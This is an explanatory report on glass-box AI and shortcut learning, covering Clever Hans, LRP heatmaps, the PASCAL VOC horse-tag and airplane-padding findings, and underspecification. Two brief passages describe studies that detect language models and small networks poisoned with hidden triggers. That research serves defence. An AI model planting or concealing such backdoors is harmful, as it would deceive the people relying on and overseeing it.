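# Glass-Box AI: Inspecting Which Information a Model Relies On

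## What a glass box is, and how a model can be right for the wrong reason

A glass box is an AI system whose use of its inputs people can inspect and follow. With a black box, people can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow how the system gets from one to the other. The distinction matters because a system can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, software that labels photographs might identify airplanes by the blue sky behind them, and nobody would notice until someone gave it a picture of an airplane in a hangar.

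Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Bagchi (2023), a computer engineer at Purdue University, describes three parts of such a system in Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*. The training data are the examples, such as photographs of dogs. The algorithm is the procedure that finds patterns in them. The model is the result, and it is the part that people use. In this example, the model identifies whether and where a dog appears in a new photograph.

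A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "airplane" and "other". Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's answers on the training data mostly match the correct ones. Nobody chooses the individual weights or writes down what each unit is for.

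Developers then score the model on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. They usually split one collection at random, so the training and test sets differ only in their particular examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the limits of this method. It reveals when a model has merely fitted the peculiarities of its training examples, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that both work on that kind of data. In use, the model may receive a different kind of data, such as scans from another hospital or photographs from another season. This difference between the data used for training and testing and the data the model receives later is called distribution shift.

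### Several things called a glass box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps proprietary. One can occur without the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions a tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, which is a black box because it is secret, although its documentation indicates that humans could understand it. A court order could end that secrecy, but it would not make a complicated function any easier to understand.

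The term "glass box" is even looser. In *InterpretML*, a Microsoft software package, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) use "glassbox" to mean a model designed for interpretability, such as a short list of if-then rules. Bagchi uses the term for a system whose algorithm, training data and model are all publicly available. He adds that researchers still describe aspects of such systems as black boxes because they do not fully understand how the algorithms operate.

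In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) use "glass box" to mean checks placed around a system, rather than a readable model or disclosure. People first translate a value into a norm that can be checked. For a system that advises on mortgages, they might decide that privacy means using only personal information that the tax agency already holds. A monitor then checks that no other personal information enters the system. This works on any system, including one whose internals nobody may examine. However, the monitor can confirm that every input was permitted without showing which one led to a loan being refused.

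The term's meaning has not settled since. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) uses "Glassbox Framework" for a design in which a language model only translates text into and out of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities. The reasoning happens in the network, so an applicant for a benefit could point to the link she disputes. Leonelli describes the translation step, which turns the applicant's own words into the facts used in that reasoning, as unsolved.

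In the rest of this report, "glass box" means a system whose use of its inputs people can inspect and follow. A short rule list usually qualifies. A fully disclosed neural network qualifies only if somebody can work out from the disclosed material which information its outputs depend on. Putting a monitor around a system does not make the system a glass box.

### Why published weights are not enough

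Some developers publish their models' weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses "open-weight" only for models that come with the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who downloads all this has a complete description of the network and can repeat every multiplication, but may still not know whether the model responds to wings or to sky. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) says that people can inspect the internal workings of an open model, but the networks' complexity makes the findings hard to use.

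Having the training data and source code as well helps less than one might hope. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), researchers who have the algorithm, its settings, the data and the code have a complete representation of how the network learns, yet they can rarely predict even roughly how a given choice of starting weights will affect that learning. This result is about training and bears only indirectly on reading the finished network, but in both cases researchers can have full access and still lack practical understanding.

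In the newest evidence, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute showed raw weights to two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 12 of 12 attempts, both named the game that a small network played, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were not guessing. On three new games, Astra recovered where objects sit on the board, which a simple heatmap of the input layer also shows to a human, but it mostly missed how the game works, such as which action does what. In a separate trial, Astra picked out, in 10 of 10 runs, a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training. It never found the trigger, the particular input that sets off the bad behavior, which is what matters to someone who wants to know which information a model uses.

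The same study had much more success with a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra had written the network's weights itself, making only 815 of the 20,486 nonzero. Two language models translated the network back into ordinary program code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code also showed that the network tracks the ball and ignores the bricks. A neural network can therefore be a glass box, but this one is readable because Astra started with a plan and turned it into weights. Ordinary training sets nearly all of a network's weights and follows no plan that anyone could recover.

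Researchers at Oxford have trained a language model to read the weights of other neural networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it on networks with hidden triggers, a kind of tampering they had kept out of its training. Given one tampered and one clean network, it ranked the tampered one as more suspicious about 93% of the time for the standard form of the attack, and about 81% of the time across a more varied set. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard attacks, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. All these networks had roughly 2,000 weights. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to need too much computation to be practical beyond a few million weights, and today's language models have billions.

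### The horse that could not count

The standard example of a right answer with the wrong basis is Hans, a horse that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting him in Berlin in 1904. Thousands of spectators, including experienced trainers, watched for signals and found none. Hans also answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and reported that there were none.

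*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that settled the matter. Pfungst held up number cards, sometimes letting the questioner see the number and sometimes hiding it from everyone but Hans. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when the questioner didn't. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the same sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

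Large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly did not. An experimenter who only partly removes a cue can easily conclude that it makes no difference, as happened in earlier attempts with smaller blinders. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signal.

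The signal was a tiny change in the questioner's posture. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly raised their heads with a slight jerk, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then deliberately made Hans give wrong answers. He asked for 13, stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

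At the exhibitions the questioner normally knew the answer, so the head movement came with the right number every time. No number of similar exhibitions could have shown whether the answers came from arithmetic or from watching heads.

### Shortcuts, intended evidence and reliance

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) uses the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that does well on its test data by the same kind of luck. Its examples include a prize-winning image classifier that recognized horses by a photographer's copyright mark and airplane classifiers that relied on artifacts of the padding around the picture. A cue is any piece of information in the input that a model could use, such as a wing, a patch of sky or a watermark. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere, and that the people responsible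 for the model did not want it to use. The cues they did want it to use are the intended evidence.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have solved the original task, and nothing in the training pictures favored shape.

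The weight-reading model at Oxford took a similar shortcut during its development. Kabra and colleagues wanted it to use a small network's weights to calculate what one block of that network would produce. Its accuracy stalled at 45%. They then found that a classifier could reach 45.1% using only the numbers fed into the block and ignoring the block's weights.

People decide which cues count as intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A watery background is a shortcut if the aim is to identify the bird, but if the aim is to sort by habitat, the water is the intended evidence and the bird's features are the shortcut. An auditor therefore cannot determine the intended evidence from the model's weights and has to get it from the people responsible, preferably in writing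 and before the tests begin. The paper also separates shortcuts that exist in nature, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those introduced when the pictures are collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird photographs. Better collection can remove the signature, but adding more ordinary photographs will not remove the link between waterbirds and water.

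Reliance, by contrast, is something to measure. It is how much a model's output changes when someone alters one cue and holds everything else fixed. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, for instance its score for "airplane" on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x′ be the same input with the cue altered. Then

reliance on the cue = the average of f(x) − f(x′) over a set of inputs.

The auditor has to alter every picture in the same direction, for example by always removing the sky. If the auditor removes the sky from some pictures and adds it to others, the positive and negative differences can cancel, and the value can be near zero even for a model that depends wholly on sky. An airplane classifier should rely heavily on wings, so a high value is not in itself a fault.

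### The blue-sky rule

Suppose a classifier has learned only one rule, which is to answer "airplane" if a picture contains blue sky and "other" if it doesn't. Its developers test it on 1,000 pictures of airplanes and 1,000 pictures of other things. As in the training data, blue sky appears in 90% of the airplane pictures and 10% of the rest. They later deploy it at an airport, where most of the airplanes are on the ground and many of the other pictures are taken outdoors.

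| | Airplane pictures with sky | Other pictures with sky | Airplanes right | Others right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 90% | 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| At the airport | 20% | 60% | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 30% |

Tossing a coin would score about 50%. The rule is the same in both rows; only the pictures differ.

The developers could not have learned this from their score. A classifier that relied on the wings and got one picture in ten wrong would also have scored 90%, and it might have kept that score at the airport. A test with a million pictures in the same proportions would still have given both classifiers the same score. Sorting the 200 errors by background would have shown that every missed airplane lacked sky and every false alarm had it, but someone would have needed to suspect the sky already to sort them that way.

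Measuring reliance can distinguish the two classifiers without testing them at an airport. The developers' test includes 1,000 pictures that contain sky, 900 of airplanes and 100 of other things. Painting out only the sky in each picture changes the sky rule's output from 1 to 0 every time, so its reliance on the sky is 1. Painting out only the wings does not change its output.

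## An airplane classifier that used the sky

The blue-sky rule is invented, but researchers have found a real image classifier that came close to it. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) compared an older and a newer model on the same photographs and concluded that the older one relied on backgrounds, such as the sky behind airplanes, while the newer one ignored them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined the same two models with a new method and found that the newer model did use some background at the edges of airplane pictures. The researchers had added that background themselves.

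### Two models and their scores

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that computer vision researchers used for years to compare models. It has 20 categories, including airplanes, boats, horses and sofas, and one picture can belong to several of them. A model gives each picture a separate score for each category.

The older model is a Fisher-vector classifier. It describes the edges and textures in many small, overlapping patches of a grayscale version of the photograph. For each of eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), it summarizes in numbers how the patches compare with 256 typical kinds of patch. The score is a weighted sum of all these numbers. Because each area has its own weights, training can give smooth texture a high weight in the top left quarter and a different weight elsewhere.

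The newer model is a neural network. It first learned to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and the researchers then trained it further on PASCAL VOC, a much smaller collection of photographs.

The researchers scored both models by average precision. For each category, a model ranks all the test pictures by score. In the basic version of the measure, one goes down the ranking and, at each real airplane, calculates what share of the pictures so far are airplanes. The average precision is the average of these shares. If a test set had only two airplanes, ranked first and third, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision would be about 83%.

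The Fisher-vector classifier scored 79.08% on airplanes, and the network scored 88.08%. On horses, their scores were close, at 80.45% and 81.60%. Someone comparing only these scores would have expected both to recognize horses about equally well in any setting.

### Sharing out a score among the pixels

To see what the scores were based on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to divide a model's score among the pixels of one picture. The result is an attribution map, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to one output. People usually draw it as a heatmap. Other methods also produce attribution maps, often with conflicting results.

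LRP starts with the score and works backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit has a share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it down to the units that fed it. The conservation rule requires that nothing gets lost or added on the way. If f(x) is the score for picture x and Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i, then in every layer

the sum of all Rᵢ = f(x).

A second formula fixes how a unit k divides its relevance. Let aᵢ be the output of a lower unit i, and let wᵢₖ be the weight on the connection from i to k. During the forward calculation, unit i contributed aᵢwᵢₖ to unit k. Going backward, it receives the same fraction of k's relevance:

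relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ ÷ (the sum of all contributions to k).

A lower unit that feeds several higher units adds up what it receives from them. Each higher unit's fractions sum to 1, so the total stays the same.

A tiny example network sees three patches of a picture, showing sky, wings and a tree. The patches feed two units, A and B, and the airplane score is twice A's output plus B's output. The patches contribute 4, 0 and −1 to A, so A's output is 3. They contribute 1, 3 and 0 to B, so B's output is 4. The score is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. A's share of the score, called its relevance, is 6, and B's is 4.

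| Patch | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 | 1 | 6 × 4/3 = 8 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 9 |
| Wings | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 3 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 | 6 × (−1/3) = −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Positive relevance marks evidence for an airplane, and negative relevance marks evidence against one. Here most of the score comes from the sky, and the tree lowers the score.

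An auditor measures reliance by changing the picture, and the result can differ from the relevance. Suppose someone paints out the sky in this example so that it contributes nothing. A now receives only −1, from the tree, and units of the usual kind output zero when their total is negative. Only the 3 from the wings remains, so the score falls from 10 to 3. Removing the sky lowers the score by 7, although the sky had a relevance of 9. A heatmap is therefore a good reason to try an edit, but an auditor can't use it to predict exactly what the edit will do.

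Bach and colleagues also warn that conservation alone does not make a heatmap meaningful. Many ways of dividing the score satisfy conservation, including some that give every input the same sign as the score. If A in the example divided its relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the tree would receive +1.2 instead of −2. The total would still be 10, but the tree would appear to be evidence for an airplane.

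The formula also produces enormous fractions when the contributions to a unit almost cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. To avoid this, the researchers added a small number to the denominator for the Fisher-vector classifier, and shared out the positive and negative contributions separately for the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also had to extend LRP to Fisher vectors, since Bach and colleagues had developed it for neural networks and some simpler image classifiers. The extension passes relevance from the score to the summary numbers, then to the patches, and then evenly to all the pixels in each patch. To check the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced parts of each picture's description with random substitutes, starting with the parts that had the highest relevance. The scores fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order, which shows only that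 the heatmaps had some connection to the classifier.

### How much relevance lies outside the airplane

A person can look at a few heatmaps and form an impression. To compare whole categories, the researchers used the rectangles that PASCAL VOC provides around each object. They defined the outside-inside relevance ratio, μ, as

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the rectangle ÷ average relevance per pixel inside it,

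and counted only pixels with positive relevance. A low value means that the evidence for the category is concentrated on the object. Suppose that 10,000 pixels inside an airplane's rectangle have an average relevance of 1.0, and 40,000 pixels outside it have an average of 0.7. Then μ is 0.70.

For airplanes, the average ratio was 0.70 for the Fisher-vector classifier and 0.09 for the network. This was the network's lowest ratio in any of the 20 categories. Boats showed a similar contrast, at 1.08 and 0.28.

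The ratio μ compares averages, so it can make the background seem less important than it is. In the worked example, the pixels outside the rectangle have a total relevance of 28,000 and those inside have 10,000, so about 74% of the relevance lies outside even though μ is well below 1. With these areas and a ratio of 0.09, about 26% would still lie outside.

The rectangles are also only rough outlines of the airplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the rectangle around an airplane angled for takeoff contains a good deal of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the airplane. The Fisher-vector classifier's score may have the opposite error. LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the patch, so some relevance from the edge of an airplane may have fallen outside the rectangle. These errors probably don't explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.09, but they make the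 exact figures less reliable.

### What the older model had learned

The Fisher-vector heatmaps for airplanes showed high relevance in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left quarter, wherever the background was smooth and empty. Anything that interrupted the background, including trees and parts of the airplane itself, had negative relevance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this result in two ways that don't quite agree. One passage says the classifier had also learned to recognize the airplanes, presumably by their sharp outlines, and used the sky as supporting evidence. Another concludes that it had learned the class "uniform image background" instead of "aeroplane". The classifier responded to a lack of edges and texture, so an overcast sky or a plain wall might have worked just as well. Blue could not have been the cue, because the classifier worked from gray pictures.

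The same classifier used the water in the lower part of the picture to recognize boats. Boats below the horizon and people in front of the water had negative relevance because they covered the water, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. For a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the heatmap showed strong evidence against a boat, and the classifier labeled the wreck an airplane. The network's heatmap for the same picture had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck.

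The researchers partly blame the classifier's design for this. Its separate weights for each area of the image make it easy to learn that water belongs at the bottom and sky at the top. The training set was also small and lacked variety. The network had already been trained on many more kinds of picture in ImageNet, including zebras and several breeds of cat, so it had learned ways to recognize objects before it was used on PASCAL VOC.

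### The tag on the horse pictures

The oddest heatmaps were for pictures of horses. In some, the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance was almost entirely in the bottom left corner, away from the horse, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had worked with the collection for almost a decade without noticing the link between the tag and horses.

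The evidence for the sky came from heatmaps, but the researchers could easily edit the tag to test its effect. They removed it from a horse picture that the classifier had labeled correctly. The classifier no longer recognized a horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the classifier had correctly labeled as not a horse, and it now labeled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output.

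Removing the tag showed that the classifier's answer for that picture depended on it, and adding the tag showed that it was enough to produce a wrong answer. Pfungst had used the second kind of test when he deliberately made Hans tap wrong answers.

These demonstrations used individual pictures. To test the whole category, the researchers compared horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the network was largely unaffected. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because pictures from one website may be alike in other ways.

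A similar comparison was misleading in the same way, suggesting that the network used show-jumping hurdles to recognize horses. Both models did better on horse pictures that contained hurdles, but the heatmaps supported reliance on hurdles only for the Fisher-vector classifier. The network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Horses at a hurdle tend to appear in mid-jump and from the front, and the network was good at recognizing them in that pose. Comparing pictures with and without a cue can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of whatever usually appears with it.

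The outside-inside ratio would not have revealed the tag. For horses, the ratio was 0.40 with the Fisher-vector classifier, lower than for seven other categories, including birds and sofas. The tag covers few pixels and appears in a minority of the pictures, so the averages hide it. The researchers found it by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which takes too long for a large collection and had caused them to miss something.

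### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

In their 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. The idea is that pictures with similar heatmaps probably got their labels for similar reasons. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every test picture in one category.
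2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that most resemble it. The researchers used the logarithm of the number of pictures, which comes to about five links each for 200 pictures.
4. Work out from the links how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
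5. Look at the pictures and heatmaps in each group and decide what they have in common.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. A table W records the links between heatmaps, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, D, lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal and has zeros elsewhere. The method then finds the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups of heatmaps that have no links between them.

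Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with each heatmap linked to every other in its group and to none outside it. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a single link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate groups, so the researchers looked for such a jump, which they call an eigengap. They used a rescaled version of L so they could compare categories with different numbers of pictures.

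The researchers first tried SpRAy on the horse pictures, where they already knew about the tag. The Fisher-vector heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment. The network's heatmaps formed one group. The photographs also formed one group when the researchers clustered them without heatmaps, so sorting the pictures by appearance would not have exposed the tag.

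Then they ran it on every category. The network's airplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between their eigenvalues, although they had seemed to show the model focusing on the object. One small group of pictures had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The researchers had not noticed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by eye.

SpRAy was less effective at revealing the older model's use of the sky, which was hard to see in the eigenvalues. The researchers noticed it only when they looked closely at a two-dimensional plot that places similar heatmaps close together. This is probably because an eigengap appears when a model handles some pictures differently from the rest. If the model uses the same shortcut for nearly all the pictures in a category, there may be only one large group and no gap. An auditor who finds a single group still has to examine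 the heatmaps in it.

### Six ways to fill the border

The relevance at the top and bottom came from padding, which was added to make the pictures square. The network accepts only square pictures, and most photographs are wider than they are tall. The researchers scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels, filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge, and then cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. For a photograph in the common 4:3 format, padding makes up about 15% of the network's input, in two bands at the top and bottom. When an airplane is in the air, these bands are usually smooth and blue.

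The researchers suspected that the network had learned to treat such bands as a sign of an airplane. They tested this by making the pictures square in six different ways and comparing the network's airplane scores. The table shows the average result for pictures that contain airplanes.

| Method | What is at the border | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | The pixels at the edge, repeated | Baseline |
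| Sky-blue color | One shade of blue from a test picture | Fell least |
| Cropping | No padding, only the largest central square | Fell more than with sky blue |
| Mirroring | A reflection of the picture's own content | Fell |
| Random color | One random color for each picture | Fell much more than with sky blue |
| Random noise | A random value for each pixel | Fell most |

The fall with random noise is weak evidence on its own, because the network had never seen pictures with noisy borders and strange input can lower a score for many reasons. Cropping has a similar problem, since it also makes the airplane larger and may cut off its ends. The comparison between colors is more informative. Sky blue and a random color are equally smooth and artificial, but sky blue lowered the score much less. In two of the pictures shown in the paper, it even raised the score slightly above the baseline.

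The researchers then repeated the test on pictures without airplanes, so a better view of an airplane could not explain a higher airplane score. Borders of a suitable plain color raised the score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Plain padding raised the score more in about 3,800 wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than in about 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. This matches the heatmaps and makes sense because people tilt the camera upward to photograph airplanes in flight, which keeps roofs and trees out of the picture.

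The network had therefore learned to use smooth, sky-colored bands at the top and bottom as some of its evidence for an airplane, but it did not depend mainly on them. When the researchers replaced the padding with noise, the relevance at the border disappeared, but the middle of the heatmap, where the airplane was, stayed almost the same. They measured changes in the airplane score and not in average precision, so the experiment does not show how many airplanes the network would miss without the bands. They expected false alarms to matter more in practice than missed airplanes, since a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many of them.

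The score of 88.08% could not have revealed any of this, because the researchers had prepared the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, and both contained the bands. The original photographs had no bands, so someone who checked only those files for misleading cues would have missed them. An auditor needs to examine the input exactly as the model receives it.

### Beyond the photographs

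Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a network that plays the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. The heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that players use to hit the ball, and the network never used them. Instead, it kept the ball passing over a scoring switch by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty. The game's rules allow this, but a real pinball machine would soon have ended the game. Whether this strategy counts as a shortcut depends on whether the network's developers wanted a high score or a good pinball player.

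*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) adapts SpRAy to models that detect the disease in brain scans. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so the researchers first warp each one to fit a standard brain, where a given position always corresponds to the same part of the anatomy. Ordinary photographs have no standard layout, which is probably why the horse tag formed two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A cue that could appear anywhere in the picture might not form a group at all.

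In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy for a harder task, sorting pictures by whether they contained a shortcut in collections where the shortcut almost always accompanied the right answer. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few pictures broke the pattern. Those few pictures, such as airplanes without sky, are the ones an auditor most needs to find. Still, Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labeling every picture by hand.

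## Is it enough to test a model's results?

The airplane score of 88% did not reveal that the network used the padding, but developers could have discovered this without a heatmap by testing pictures with other borders. Holm (2023), writing about medicine, names two opposing views on whether testing is enough. On the Explanation View, doctors must have access to an explanation of why a system produced its output. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed established checks of safety and reliability. Holm defends the Explanation View.

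The argument for inspecting a model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models that tie on a test can rely on different cues.
2. The conditions in which people use a model differ from those of the test.
3. Nobody can list every difference in advance.
4. So knowing which cues a model relies on adds information about where it will fail.

The conclusion is only that inspection adds to testing, not that it can replace it. It also depends on the assumption that people can identify the cues correctly, which some critics deny.

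### Equal scores from different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that models with equal test scores can differ. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

One of their examples is simple enough to work out by hand. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

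β − 1/D.

Early case counts in an epidemic can determine only the difference between the transmission rate β and the recovery rate 1/D, where D is the average time a patient stays infectious. If that difference is 0.3, the counts fit both β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20. About 3% of the population would be infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 58% in the second. More early counts would not help distinguish the two cases, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

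Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, which allows far more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times on the same data, changing little except the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular behavior.

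| Task | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling photographs | 50 | 75.9% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | On heavily pixelated pictures, 19.7% right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender shares in real jobs of 0.3 to 0.7 |
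| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation with gender shares in real jobs of 0.26 to 0.51 |

The photograph result shows only that the copies react differently to pixelation, not which cues they use. The language results come closer to identifying the cues. For the sentence task, the researchers had a model rate how similar "a woman is walking" is to "a doctor is walking", then replaced "woman" with "man" and compared the two ratings. They repeated this for many professions and checked whether the differences followed the actual share of women in each job. Some copies relied on gender much more than others, and it was hard to tell which ones from their accuracy.

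The clearest case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the hospital records of 703,782 American patients. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who need watching, so the timing and choice of tests partly reflect how the staff work. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions.

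Some of that fall is reasonable, because kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests carry real medical information. It is harder to justify the difference between two versions of the model that differed only in their random seed. One was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, and the decisions that flipped were mostly different in each.

Readable models can be underspecified too. The researchers built 1,000 simple weighted sums that predict eye pressure from genes, choosing different representatives from groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on other participants. Although anyone could see which variants each sum used, the British data weren't enough to tell which choice of variants would also work well for other participants.

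### Differences that nobody thought to test

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test images, but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Developers intend such models for clinics short of doctors, which may own many types of camera.

Someone had thought of cameras, though, so a defender of testing can reply that developers should add them to their list of stress tests. But a model that passes every test on the list may still fail one that nobody thought of, because results on one stress test are mostly a poor guide to results on another. The researchers gave 100 copies of a language model a range of stress tests on whether one sentence follows from another. Results on different tests were usually only weakly correlated, except for some pairs that targeted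 the same weakness.

A smaller experiment produced an unplanned failure. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of parentheses true or false. Either of two rules gave the right answer on the training data. A model could check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or whether it was properly nested, with every parenthesis paired off and the opening one first in each pair. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings where the two rules disagree.

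| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening parenthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | True |
| `(()` | False | False | True |
| `())(` | True | False | True |
| `)(` | True | False | False |

Most models fell into two groups, one for each expected rule. A small third group followed the rule in the last column, which depends only on the first symbol. These models could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, since it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

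This supports the premise that nobody can list every difference in advance, but it is also a problem for inspection. An auditor who used only ordinary strings to measure what the model relies on could easily have missed the first-symbol rule, because the rule had no detectable effect there.

### Predicting a failure from the inside

Li and colleagues also tested the argument's conclusion directly by trying to predict each model's rule from its internal activity on ordinary strings alone. They examined attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how strongly it draws on each position in the input. Some heads distinguished the positions where too many parentheses had closed from the other positions. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings.

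When the researchers switched heads off to see what they did, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, even though these heads predicted it. The heads were a sign of the rule without causing it. An auditor might therefore predict a failure correctly while being wrong about the mechanism behind it.

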